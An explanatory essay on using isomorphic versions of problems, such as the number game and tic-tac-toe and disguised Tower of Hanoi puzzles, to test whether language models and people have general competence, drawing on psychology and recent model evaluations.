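# Testing whether a language model's competence is general by posing the same problem in different forms

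## What isomorphic problems are and what the test is meant to show

Two problems are isomorphic when they have the same underlying structure and differ only in presentation, such as the story, names, notation or layout. Psychologists have used such problems since the 1960s to study how people solve puzzles. Researchers now use them to test whether a language model that solves a problem in one form can solve that kind of problem in general. The question arises because problems with the same structure can differ in difficulty. In experiments with disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, people took up to sixteen times as long on one version as on another. A cognitive science paper, *Thinking With a Mouse*, compares isomorphic problems to optical illusions because both reveal mental processes that ordinary cases hide.

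### A number game and its double

Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9. Neither may pick a number already taken, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. If the numbers run out before anyone wins, the game is a draw.

There are eight ways to win, which we can list by their largest number. If the largest is 9, the other two must sum to 6, so they are 1 and 5 or 2 and 4. If it is 8, the others must sum to 7, so they are 1 and 6, 2 and 5, or 3 and 4. If it is 7, they must sum to 8, so they are 2 and 6 or 3 and 5. If it is 6, they must sum to 9, so they are 4 and 5. The largest number can't be 5 or less, because 5 + 4 + 3 is only 12, which is short of the 15 needed to win.

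Now write the nine numbers in a square:

```
8  1  6
3  5  7
4  9  2
```

This is a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.

| Line of the square | Numbers on it |
|---|---|
| Top row | 8 + 1 + 6 = 15 |
| Middle row | 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 |
| Bottom row | 4 + 9 + 2 = 15 |
| Left column | 8 + 3 + 4 = 15 |
| Middle column | 1 + 5 + 9 = 15 |
| Right column | 6 + 7 + 2 = 15 |
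| Diagonal from top left | 8 + 5 + 2 = 15 |
| Diagonal from top right | 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 |

The eight lines are exactly the eight winning triples, so the number game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe. Picking a number is the same as marking a cell, and holding three numbers that sum to 15 is the same as holding three cells in a row.

The University of Kentucky's teaching handout *Game of Fifteen* explains how a class found the square by counting the winning triples each number belongs to. The number 5 belongs to four, just as the centre of a tic-tac-toe board lies on four lines. The other odd numbers belong to two each, like the cells in the middle of each side, and the even numbers belong to three, like the corners. With 5 in the centre and 1 above it, 9 has to go below. With 3 on the left, 7 has to go on the right. The number 2 shares triples with 7 and with 9, so it goes in the corner between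 them, which determines the remaining corners.

A short game illustrates the match. Ann opens with 9 and Ben takes 8. Ann takes 2, so Ben must take 4 to stop 9 + 2 + 4. Ben now holds 8 and 4, which forces Ann to take 3. Then Ben takes 6 and threatens to finish with either 1 (8 + 6 + 1) or 5 (4 + 6 + 5). Ann can stop only one of these. On the square, Ben holds three corners and needs one more cell to complete either the top row or a diagonal, which is a familiar fork in tic-tac-toe.

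The two games have the same structure, with nine things to take, alternate turns and eight winning triples. They differ in presentation, since one uses numbers and sums and the other uses cells and lines. A state is a position in the game, including who holds what and whose turn it is. The problem space is the set of all states together with the moves between them. Brancaccio and Stefanutti (2026), in *An application of procedural knowledge space theory*, compare a problem space to a city in which someone has to get from home to work by any of several routes. Two problems are isomorphs when their states, moves and goals match one to one, so that a solution to either translates into a solution to the other.

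A person who never loses at tic-tac-toe could in principle never lose at the number game, by translating each number into a cell, but people don't make that translation automatically. The psychologist John Michon wrote in 1967 that although the games are "mathematically equivalent, they are likely to differ psychologically", since one requires addition and subtraction and the other a picture of the board. His passage is reproduced in ideonexus' *Numerical Tic-Tac-Toe*. Brancaccio and Stefanutti gave 148 Italian students 36 problems from the number game and even laid the numbers out in a magic square. Afterwards only 55% said they knew a similar game, and all of those named tic-tac-toe. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that this group had mastered more of the problems than the others. The students weren't assigned to these groups, so those who noticed the similarity may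 have played better because of it, or they may already have been better at puzzles.

Presentation also affects what people learn. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998), in *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms of a Common Strategy*, had 90 undergraduates play versions of tic-tac-toe against a computer until they had drawn ten games in a row. One version used lines, another used numbers, and a third used circles containing coloured dots, where a player won by getting three circles with a dot of the same colour. The computer always moved first, and the only way to draw was to take a corner (an even number, in the number version) on each of the first two moves and then keep blocking. Students found the number version hardest. More of them also completed it by repeating one fixed sequence of moves, and their written notes gave no sign that they knew any other even number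 would have worked as well. Ten draws in a row cannot distinguish these students from those who understood the rule.

### The inference from form to competence

Posing the same problem in different forms should distinguish general competence from shortcuts, which get accepted answers by relying on features of the presentation or the grader. General competence applies to the structure of a problem, so it should still work when the presentation changes, whereas a shortcut should fail once the features it relies on change.

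This inference is imperfect in both directions: a competent solver may stumble on an awkward form, and a shortcut may survive the change.

Pictures are a good example of the awkward form. *ComplexityWorld* (Pan, Li and Tang, 2026) tested models that can read images on problems of routing, scheduling and packing. A generator made each problem, one program drew it as a scene, and another checked whether an answer met every constraint. On a set of 234 problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol solved 93.6% from a written record of the objects and constraints, 21.4 percentage points more than from the pictures. The record contained no hint of the solution, so most of the model's failures with pictures came from extracting the problem from the image. If the test is of planning rather than sight, that extraction is an auxiliary demand, meaning something the presentation requires that is not part of the competence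 under test. Success rates differed by as much as 38.3 percentage points even between pictures of equivalent problems.

A shortcut can work equally well on every version of a problem, as in the ordering task that Jiang and Zhai (2026) built to test models in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The prompt describes a queue by comparing neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. An equivalent version restates some comparisons in reverse ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the sentences. A model can find the answer by following the chain from one person to the next, but it can also use a shortcut. The person at the front of the queue appears in only one comparison, and is in front there, so that sentence alone gives the answer. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that the shortcut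 works just as well in both versions, and a model that used it would pass without linking two facts together.

Jiang and Zhai treat correct answers on every equivalent version as necessary for competence, but not as proof of it. A finite set of trials can reveal a violation, but it can't establish that a solver would succeed on sizes and wordings that weren't tried. The condition is strict because a solver that knows the rule but loses its place in a very long list also fails. Jiang and Zhai accept this and say that paired answers alone do not show why a solver failed.

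### Competence and performance

The test draws on a distinction from linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on actual occasions. People who know their grammar still lose track of long sentences and make slips when they are tired, so their mistakes are poor evidence that they lack the knowledge. People can also perform well without competence, as when a tourist flawlessly recites a guidebook phrase in a language they barely know.

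Scores on AI tests can understate or overstate a model's competence, and Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found both errors in one experiment, reported in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few small coloured grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 got 77.1% right when the grids came as text, with a code number for each colour, and 5.6% when they came as images. People working from images got 73%. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. One puzzle called for the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, working from text, gave a rule that took the rarest code numbers, sorted them and returned the second smallest. The answer was correct, but the code numbers were arbitrary, so renumbering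 the colours could make the same rule return the wrong colour without changing the puzzle.

With images, a substantial share of the rules captured the intended idea even though the models could not produce the right grid. So accuracy overstated the models' competence in text and understated it in images. This conclusion depends on human judgement of what each rule meant. A stated rule also may not describe how the model reached its answer, although the grid matched the rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

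A single accuracy figure on a fixed set of questions cannot show any of this because, as Jiang and Zhai point out, it combines the effects of language understanding, memorised items, shortcuts and actual reasoning. They cite a finding by Chung and colleagues that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, scored higher on two tests of logic when prompted to avoid logical reasoning. The higher scores are very unlikely to have come from logical reasoning.

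Memorisation is a particular worry because published test questions circulate on the web and end up in training data. Suppose two models both score 80 on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. The first works out every answer and gets 20 wrong. The second has seen 60 of the questions before and guesses the other 40, getting half of them right. If all 100 questions are reworded so that the second model no longer recognises them, its score should drop to about 50, while the first model should still score about 80. New questions with the same style of wording would also expose the second model, but they wouldn't expose a model that had learned to infer answers from patterns in the phrasing.

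With queues of 1,024 people, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of Jiang and Zhai's original questions correctly. It answered both versions correctly in only 56.8% of the pairs, and exactly one correctly in nearly a third. Flipping a coin for each answer would get 50% of the original questions right, and both versions right in 25% of pairs, so the model did better than guessing but worse than it would have by applying the ordering rule every time.

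### What a language model does

A language model continues text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Developers train the model on a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that govern these computations, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text.

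Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that nothing in the training objective requires a model to show invariance, which means giving equivalent answers to equivalent presentations of a problem. When a model does show it, Højer attributes the agreement to regularities in the training text, not built-in logic, and concludes that "reasoning" is the wrong word for it. The point about the objective seems right, but the objective does not rule out invariance either, so we have to measure how much of it a given model has.

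Most current models also go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and an automatic grader scores each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. If the grader checks only the final answer, a shortcut that reaches it earns the same reward as a sound method. Models trained this way usually write out long working before they answer, and the tokens in that working are called reasoning tokens.

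Reasoning tokens make a large difference to performance. On queues of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 got 77.1% of Jiang and Zhai's original questions right without them. At its highest setting, it used about 2,000 per question and got 99.9% right on the original versions and 99.4% on the equivalent ones. A tester who had seen only the 77.1% would have badly underrated the model. The higher scores alone might have led a tester to overrate it, because in a separate batch with 2,048 people, the same setting got 94% on the original versions and 65% on the equivalent ones. That batch also differed in other aspects of presentation, so length alone may not explain the drop.

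To run the test, a researcher chooses a competence to test and a problem structure that requires it. The researcher then creates problems with that structure and a reliable way to check the answers, writes each problem in two or more forms, and confirms that the structure is still the same. The model receives each version in a separate session so that one answer cannot help with another. The researcher scores the versions in pairs and looks closely at the pairs in which the model got only one right, since either a shortcut or an auxiliary demand could have produced them.

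## Why people find one form of a problem harder than another

In the Tower of Hanoi, three disks of different sizes sit in a stack on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the rightmost peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, calls puzzles of this kind "knowledge-lean", because the instructions contain everything a person needs to solve them. If people find one version much harder than another, a lack of expert knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

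John Hayes and Herbert Simon began publishing experiments on disguised versions of the puzzle in 1974. Every version has 27 states, because each of the three disks can be on any of three pegs (3 × 3 × 3), and the legal moves connect those states in the same way.

### Monsters and globes

The two best-known disguised versions of the puzzle involve three monsters, small, medium and large, who hold three globes of the same three sizes. At the start the sizes don't match, and the goal is for each monster to hold a globe of its own size. In the Move version, the monsters pass globes to one another. In the Change version, each monster keeps its globe but can make it grow or shrink. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) lists three rules for each version, which match the rules of the original puzzle.

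| | Tower of Hanoi | Move version | Change version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Move one disk at a time. | Transfer one globe at a time. | Change one globe at a time. |
| Rule 2 | Move only the top disk on a peg. | If a monster holds two globes, transfer only the larger. | If two globes are the same size, change only the one that the larger monster holds. |
| Rule 3 | Don't put a disk on a smaller one. | Don't transfer a globe to a monster that holds a larger globe. | Don't change a globe to the size of a larger monster's globe. |

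In the Move version, the globes correspond to disks and the monsters to pegs. The size order is reversed, so the large globe, which is always free to move, corresponds to the smallest disk. In the Change version, the monsters correspond to disks and the three possible globe sizes to pegs. Two monsters with globes of the same size correspond to two disks on one peg, with the larger monster on top.

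We translate between the two monster versions by swapping monsters and globes. "The medium monster holds the large globe" becomes "the large monster holds a medium globe". If the medium monster then passes the large globe to the large monster, the equivalent move in the Change version is to grow the large monster's globe from medium to large.

Here is a complete solution in all three forms. The disks start and finish on separate pegs instead of in a stack, to match the monsters' goal.

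| | Tower of Hanoi | Move version | Change version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Medium disk on the left peg, small disk in the middle, large disk on the right | Small monster has the medium globe, medium monster the large globe, large monster the small globe | Medium monster has a small globe, large monster a medium globe, small monster a large globe |
| Move 1 | Small disk: middle to right | Large globe: medium monster to large monster | Large monster's globe: medium to large |
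| Move 2 | Medium disk: left to middle | Medium globe: small monster to medium monster | Medium monster's globe: small to medium |
| Move 3 | Small disk: right to middle | Large globe: large monster to medium monster | Large monster's globe: large to medium |
| Move 4 | Large disk: right to left | Small globe: large monster to small monster | Small monster's globe: large to small |
| Move 5 | Small disk: middle to right | Large globe: medium monster to large monster | Large monster's globe: medium to large |

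No shorter solution exists. In the Move version, the medium monster can't take the medium globe while it holds the large one, so move 1 makes move 2 possible. Later, the large monster can't give up the small globe while it also holds the large one, so move 3 makes move 4 possible. A solver who sees these two pairs of moves has almost solved the puzzle.

### How large the difference is

Hayes and Simon found that people took about twice as long, on average, on the Change version as on the Move version. In a 1985 study, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tried a wider range of versions of the puzzle and found ratios of up to 16 to 1. According to VanLehn, people averaged 29.39 minutes on the hardest version and 1.83 minutes on the easiest, the original puzzle with disks and pegs.

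These averages depend a lot on who takes part. *Thinking With a Mouse* gives three for people who solved the Change version without a model to manipulate: 29 minutes in Hayes and Simon's work, 14 minutes in a comparison group from the 1985 study, and 42 minutes for six undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Even 14 minutes is more than seven times the 1.83 minutes for the Tower, so the difference is large in every group, but the ratio is not always 16 to 1.

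Because the versions are isomorphic, they have the same number of states, the same choice of moves at each state and the same shortest solution length, so none of these can explain why one is harder. A new story doesn't explain it by itself either. In another puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river under certain restrictions. VanLehn reports that when researchers replaced the missionaries and cannibals with elves and men, or other pairs of creatures, solution times and patterns of moves did not measurably change. In 1988 he thought it was not yet clear why some changes of story affect difficulty and others don't.

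One plausible explanation is that a solver checks moves the same way whether the travellers are cannibals or elves. The monster stories, however, change how the solver has to check a move.

### What the solver has to keep in mind

In the Move version, Rule 2 requires the solver to compare two globes held by one monster, which people do fairly quickly. Rule 3 requires the solver to compare globes held by different monsters, which takes longer because the solver has to keep the size of one globe in mind while looking at the other.

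In the Change version, the size the solver needs to check doesn't exist yet, so the solver has to imagine the globe after the change and then compare it with a real one. Kotovsky and Kushmerick calculate that a move in this version always requires the solver to imagine one more thing than the equivalent move in the Move version.

In one experiment, people briefly saw single moves from a puzzle about monsters and globes and judged whether each move was legal. They responded more slowly when they had to imagine more monsters and globes to make the judgement. The number of objects and places that a solver has to keep in mind also predicted which versions of the whole puzzle would be hardest.

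But the differences on single moves were too small to explain the very large differences in total time. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon therefore looked at how people's moves changed over the course of a solution, and found two phases. In the exploratory phase, people moved slowly, often broke the rules, and ended up as far from the goal as when they started. Then they solved the puzzle in a quick run of nearly faultless moves, usually in the last minute or so. This final run took about the same time in every version, but the exploratory phase took much longer in the harder ones.

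The researchers think this happens because people in the exploratory phase can't plan even two moves ahead. In the first pair of moves in the solution above, the solver wants to give the medium globe to the medium monster but notices that the large globe is in the way. The solver must choose somewhere to put the large globe, check that this transfer is legal, remember the original aim, and check the second transfer in an imagined position. The rules are still unfamiliar, so they take up memory too. The solver loses track of something and makes an illegal move or settles for an easier one that doesn't help.

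With practice, people need less effort to remember the rules, which frees them to plan two moves at a time. Two of these pairs and a final move are enough to solve the problem.

The timing of moves supports this account. In the final run, people typically paused before the first move, made the second quickly, paused again before the third, and made the last two quickly. We would expect this pattern if they planned moves 1 and 2 together, then moves 3 and 4, and finished with the obvious fifth. If they had planned each move separately, or all five at once, they would have paused in different places. Late in the exploratory phase, people also reached positions that called for such a pair of moves, but they made the two together no more often than chance.

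The psychologist John Anderson explained the two phases differently. He proposed that people could plan ahead from the beginning, but that planning takes effort, so they prefer moves that seem to bring them directly closer to the goal. Kotovsky and Kushmerick think early planning is nearly impossible. Either account could explain the two phases, but the link between memory load and difficulty fits Kotovsky and Kushmerick's better.

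### A simulation with room for five items

Kotovsky and Kushmerick tested the memory explanation by writing a computer program that solves the monster puzzles with a very small working memory. The program consists of 21 if-then rules, and its memory holds about five items. They defined the load at any moment as a sum:

```
load = image load + spatial load + subgoal load + rule load
```

The image load is the number of monsters and globes the solver has to imagine for a move, and the spatial load is the number of places. The subgoal load is the number of intermediate aims, such as getting the large globe out of the way. The rule load is the effort of remembering the rule the solver is checking, measured in what psychologists call chunks, which are anything memory can treat as a single item.

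The chance that an item drops out of memory depends on how the load compares with a breakpoint, which the researchers set at five:

```
p(displacement) = 1 / (1 + 10^(breakpoint − load))
```

Each item has about a 9% chance of dropping out at a load of four, a 50% chance at five, and about a 91% chance at six. So one more item can turn a plan that usually survives into one that usually fails.

The researchers estimated the rule loads by analysing the clauses in each rule and using some data on how long people took to learn the rules.

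| | Move version | Change version |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 (which globe can go or change) | 3 chunks | 4 chunks |
| Rule 3 (where it can go, or what size it can become) | 4 chunks | 5 chunks |
| Either rule, once learned | 1 chunk | 1 chunk |

Before any learning, Rule 3 of the Change version alone brings the load to the breakpoint, even before the program represents an imagined globe. Rule 3 of the Move version leaves room for one item, which isn't enough for a plan.

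The program learns from its mistakes, as people did in the experiments, where they saw a rule again each time they broke it. Each time the program breaks a rule, it has a 60% chance of reducing that rule to one chunk in the Move version and a 30% chance in the Change version. On average, it breaks a rule about 1.7 times before learning it in the Move version and about 3.3 times in the Change version. Once the rules are learned, their load is the same in both versions.

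The researchers compared 25 runs of the program with the moves of 10 to 20 people on each of four problems, two from each version. Like people, the program went through an exploratory phase and a final run, and in most of its final runs it paused in the same places as they did. It also tended to make the same moves as people from the same positions, with an average correlation of 0.70, against 0.44 for a program that moved at random.

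These results show that a small memory could produce the human pattern, but not that it does. The researchers chose some of the program's settings, including the slower learning in the Change version, so they built in part of the difference in difficulty.

Averaged over the two starting positions, people made 15.5 legal moves in both the Move and the Change versions, but more illegal moves in the Change version (12 against 8.5). The explanation doesn't obviously predict the equal number of legal moves, since we might expect people who can't plan in the harder version to take a longer route to the goal. Any extra time must have gone into slower moves and failed attempts. The groups were small, however, so the study could have missed a modest difference in route length.

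### What makes the harder versions easier

If a problem is hard because people have to keep too much in memory, then giving them less to remember should help. With the disks and pegs of the original Tower of Hanoi puzzle, people don't have to remember that only the top disk can move, because the disks above hold the others in place.

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, distinguish external rules, which the objects in a puzzle physically enforce, from internal rules, which people have to memorise. They wrote versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle about a waitress who has to rearrange a restaurant order. In one version she moves three oranges between plates. She can move only the largest orange on a plate, and only to a plate where it will be the largest. The oranges don't physically prevent her from breaking these rules, so students had to memorise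 the rules and recite them twice without a mistake before starting.

Another version replaced the oranges with full cups of coffee that stack. A cup with another on top of it can't be moved, and a small cup placed on a larger one would spill the coffee, so the only rule students had to be told was to move one cup at a time. The legal moves were the same as with the oranges. None of the 24 students who used the cups made an error. A separate group of 24 made errors with the oranges, even though they had just recited the rules perfectly. Evidently, people can know a rule well enough to repeat it without having it available while planning.

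A problem can also be easier when a screen shows the result of each change. *Thinking With a Mouse* tested 26 students at the University of Pittsburgh on the Tower and the Change version. Twenty of them could click on objects on a screen to change them, and the other six used pencil and paper. The screen showed the result of any single change, legal or not, but the program accepted a solution only when the whole sequence was legal. On the Change version, the students with a screen took about half as long as those with paper.

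After an illegal sequence, the program sent people back only to their last legal position, so the researchers worried that people might be solving the puzzle in easy stages. They sent half of the screen group back to the beginning instead. Those students averaged 23 minutes, compared with 42 for the paper group, and their times did not differ significantly from the other screen group's. But six people is a small sample, and the paper group also had to think aloud, which may have slowed them down.

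On the Tower, students who used the screen took longer than those who used paper and made more moves, averaging over 40 compared with 10.5, when the minimum is seven. Clicking encouraged people to explore, which helps only when the alternative is hard to imagine.

The Pittsburgh researchers disagreed that the puzzle is hard because people must remember the current position. They cited an experiment in which Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon gave people physical monsters with balloons for globes, which they could inflate and deflate through valves. The balloons kept the current position visible, but people who used them took an average of 19 minutes, compared with 14 for those without them. The Pittsburgh researchers argued that people expect objects to keep their properties when they move, so they can easily picture a disk on another peg but have difficulty picturing the effects of globes that change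 size. The balloons were slow to operate, whereas the screen showed the effects of a change immediately.

This is a fair objection to the idea that people forget where the globes are, but a weaker one to Kotovsky and Kushmerick's simulation, where much of the load comes from imagining moves that haven't happened yet. In both accounts the screen helps because people can look at a result instead of imagining it, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

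Practice also reduces solution times. Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave 37 people 12 problems in each of three versions: the Tower, the Move version and one about stripping paint. All three used similar screens, and the order varied from person to person. People solved the later versions faster than the earlier ones, and their average times were all below 100 seconds. But the Move version was still the hardest and the Tower the easiest.

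### Whether solving one version helps with another

Gunzelmann and Blessing's participants improved, but only 2 of the 37 could accurately describe the relationship between the versions when asked. The researchers concluded that people had mainly carried over general ways of working on such puzzles rather than translating one version into another.

The order in which people work on two versions of a problem can affect how much they benefit. VanLehn describes several studies in which practice on a harder task helped people with an easier one, but practice on the easier task did not help with the harder one. One explanation is that the harder task requires everything the easier one does and more, so people who have learned only the easier task still have more to learn.

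Gunzelmann and Blessing found nearly the reverse. Practice on any of their versions helped with a later one, unless the later one was the Tower, probably because people were already solving it about as fast as they could. Luger and Bauer (1978), in *Transfer effects in isomorphic problem situations*, also found that what people had just done significantly affected their performance. Order mattered in all these studies, but the order that helped most was not the same. A researcher who gave everyone the versions in the same order could therefore mistake the effect of practice for a difference in difficulty.

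People often don't notice that two problems are related, so solving one doesn't help them with the other. In one study, people solved two related river-crossing puzzles in the same half-hour session. Solving one helped with the other only when the experimenters explained how the puzzles were related.

The best-known experiments on this are in *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), which used a problem about a patient with a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

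Before trying this problem, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all of them have mines that a large force would set off. The general divides the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. The students could look back at the story, and they knew from the instructions that it might contain a hint. Of these students, 76% suggested using rays from several directions, at least in part, compared with 8% of students who had read no story.

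A third group read about a general who sends small groups down different roads to put on a parade that the whole country can see. His solution was the same, but his problem was less like the doctor's, and 49% of the students applied the solution to the tumour. So even with a hint, it mattered how closely the two problems matched.

In a further experiment, students had to work out for themselves how to capture the fortress. They also had instructions to use this first problem to help solve the second if they could. Even so, only 41% of the 22 who thought of dividing the army went on to divide the rays, compared with 13% of the 23 who hadn't thought of it.

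Without a hint, the success rate is much lower. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner and Rattermann, 1991) summarises this series of experiments, reporting that about 10% of people solve the problem without reading a story, 30% after reading the fortress story, and 75% after also getting a hint to use it. Pedone (2001) gives similar figures. Since a general hint makes such a difference, most people who fail without one must remember the story well enough to use it but not think of doing so.

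Gick and Holyoak acknowledge that the two problems aren't perfect isomorphs. A large army would set off mines that destroy the army itself, whereas strong rays destroy the tissue around them. The fortress story also mentions many roads, but the medical problem doesn't mention many paths to the tumour. Gentner and Rattermann report that later experiments corrected the first mismatch and found much the same results.

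Their own experiments help explain why people miss the connection. People read a large set of stories and, about a week later, read some new ones and wrote down any old stories that came to mind. Some new stories shared characters and events with an old one but had a different plot, while others had different characters but the same underlying pattern of causes. Shared characters and events reminded people of an old story much more often than a shared pattern did. Yet when people had both stories in front of them, they could recognise the shared pattern, and they judged that pairs with the same pattern were the better guide to what would follow.

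Surface resemblance can also mislead people about which method to use. Gentner and Rattermann describe an experiment by Brian Ross, who taught people six principles of probability, each with its own story, such as one about a drunk and his keys. People did better on a test problem that resembled the story for the principle it required than on one with an unfamiliar story, and worse when the problem resembled the story for a different principle.

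### What this means for a test

Suppose a tester gave people ten minutes for each version of the Tower of Hanoi. Going by the average times, most would solve the original and many would fail the Change version. With more time, the same people would solve the Change version too, and once they knew the rules, they would finish it about as quickly as the original. The tester therefore could not conclude from the failures that these people had only learned a trick with disks and had no general ability to plan.

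A tester can guard against this mistake by finding out what each version requires of the solver before comparing scores. The tester might count what a solver has to remember or imagine to check one move, or provide the rules and current position in a form that is easy to consult. Recording illegal moves can also help show whether the solver struggled with the rules or with the plan. These reasons may not explain why language models fail on harder versions, since a model may be able to reread the rules at any point.

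People who understand a problem don't always do equally well on every version of it, so it would be a mistake to judge a model as though they did. Zhang and Norman list several other puzzles where presentation makes a large difference to people, including the card selection task, a test of reasoning about if-then rules. A fair comparison between a model and people requires human results on each version, from people who had the same time, aids and practice.

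The fortress experiments suggest adding a hint to such a test. A tester can give two groups the second version of the problem and tell only one group that the solution to the first version will help. If only the group given the hint succeeds, the difficulty lies in noticing the connection. If both groups fail, the solvers may be unable to apply the solution even when they know it is relevant.

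## Deciding what must stay the same and checking that it does

The monster puzzles match the Tower of Hanoi move for move, but the fortress and tumour problems match each other only roughly. When the match is rough, a solver may do worse on one because it is a different problem. A tester therefore has to decide what two versions must have in common, and then check that they have it.

### Matching two problem spaces

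Brancaccio and Stefanutti (2024), in *Homomorphisms between problem spaces*, define a problem space as a set of states S, a set of moves Ω and a set R of triples. A triple (a, π, b) belongs to R if the sequence of moves π leads from state a to state b. A problem is a start state and a different goal state that some sequence of moves can reach from the start.

We compare two problem spaces using a map φ, which pairs each state in the first space with a state in the second, and a map γ, which does the same for sequences of moves. Translating two joined sequences must give the same result as translating each and then joining them, so γ(πσ) = γ(π)γ(σ).

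The maps form an isomorphism if both are one-to-one, leave nothing over on either side, and meet this condition:

```
(a, π, b) is in R₁  if and only if  (φ(a), γ(π), φ(b)) is in R₂
```

For two test problems, φ must also take the start of one to the start of the other, and the goal to the goal.

A homomorphism is a looser match. In what Brancaccio and Stefanutti call a weak homomorphism, the condition holds in one direction only: every legal sequence in the first space has a legal counterpart in the second, but the second may allow things that the first forbids. The maps don't have to be one-to-one either, so several states in the first space can share a counterpart. (A strong homomorphism also allows this sharing. But if a translated sequence is legal in the second space, the original must be legal too and must end in a state with the right counterpart.)

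Their example is the Tower of London, a puzzle in which the solver moves three coloured balls between three pegs, which can hold three balls, two balls and one ball. Suppose the tall peg starts with a red ball below a green one, the short peg starts with a black ball, and the goal is a stack on the tall peg with black at the bottom, red in the middle and green on top. If we change red to green, green to black and black to red throughout, we get an isomorph. The same moves solve it, with the colours changed.

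If we ignore the colours instead, we get a homomorphism, and the puzzle's 36 positions reduce to six. Every legal move still has a counterpart, but some problems disappear. Exchanging the red and green balls on the tall peg takes several moves in the original puzzle, but in the colourless one the start and the goal are the same position. A solver could therefore master the colourless puzzle without being able to make that exchange.

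Brancaccio and Stefanutti also define two problems as psychologically equivalent if anyone who can solve one can solve the other. This is a claim about solvers, so it needs evidence from their behaviour, and a proof that the two problem spaces match can't establish it.

### What each kind of match allows us to conclude

Suppose a courier has to get from a depot to a museum using as few streets as possible. Two-way streets join the depot to the park, the depot to the station, the station to the bridge, and the bridge to the museum. A fifth street runs one way, from the museum to the park. The courier can't reach the museum through the park, so the shortest route goes through the station and over the bridge, using three streets.

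Suppose an editor has to get a document from draft to published in as few steps as possible. The document can go back and forth between draft and shelved, between draft and under review, between under review and approved, and between approved and published. A published document can also go straight to shelved, but a shelved document can't go straight to published. This is the same problem as the courier's, with draft replacing the depot, under review the station, approved the bridge, published the museum and shelved the park.

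The table compares the courier's problem with this one and with three others.

| Other problem | Match with the courier's problem | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the document | Isomorphism | A solution to either translates into a solution to the other. |
| The same map with every street two-way | Weak homomorphism from the old map to the new one | Every legal route on the old map is legal on the new one. The shortest route on the new map, through the park, is illegal on the old one. |
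| Dividing 9 by 3 | Same answer | Nothing follows about finding routes. |
| A map with 40 places | Same solution procedure | A solver who searches systematically could solve both, but the larger map requires more steps and more memory. |

The two-way map has the same five places, start and goal, so a tester could easily mistake it for an isomorph. But it has one extra legal move, which changes the answer from three to two.

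The procedure in the last row could be to list the places one street from the depot, then those two streets away, and so on until the museum appears. Another solver might work backwards from the museum. A shared procedure is therefore a weaker requirement than an isomorphism, and it depends on how the solver approaches the problem. A tester may still want it, since someone who can find routes should be able to do so on maps of different sizes. But if the solver fails on the larger map, the map's size may be the reason.

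Even an isomorph preserves only the structure of a problem, not how much the solver already knows about its subject. People know that documents usually go from draft to review, then to approval and publication. They could therefore guess the solution to the document problem without reading the rules, but nobody could guess the courier's route that way.

### The same information with different amounts of work

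A tester may also present one problem in two ways, for example as a list of streets and as a drawn map. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence between such representations. Two representations are informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if they are informationally equivalent and whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other.

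Simon drew this distinction in *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978) and illustrated it with a rectangle ABCD whose side AB is twice as long as BC. The line EF cuts the rectangle into two squares, and the diagonal AC cuts it into two triangles. The question is whether EF and AC cross inside the rectangle.

One way to answer is to prove it from the axioms of geometry, and another is to use coordinates. With A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0), C at (2, 1) and D at (0, 1), EF is the line x = 1 and AC is the line y = x/2, so they cross at (1, ½), which is inside the rectangle. A third way is to draw the figure and look. The three representations carry the same information, but most people would find the proof hardest and the drawing easiest.

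Larkin and Simon attribute much of the advantage of diagrams to easier search. To find out where the courier can go from the station, someone with a list may have to scan every sentence, while someone with a map looks at one spot. But the advantage depends on the solver. The Roman and Cyrillic alphabets are nearly isomorphic, yet a person who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic will struggle with it in Roman letters, even if they read English every day. Physics students who haven't learned to draw conclusions from diagrams benefit little from them.

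A tester can't assume that the version people find easiest will also be easiest for a language model. In the *ComplexityWorld* experiment, GPT-5.6-Sol solved far more problems from a written record than from pictures.

A picture can also leave out information that a written description contains. Simon's example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two faces could be the front. Someone could make the drawing from a description that names the front face, but couldn't tell from the drawing which face the description named. If a question depended on which face was in front, a solver with only the drawing would have to guess.

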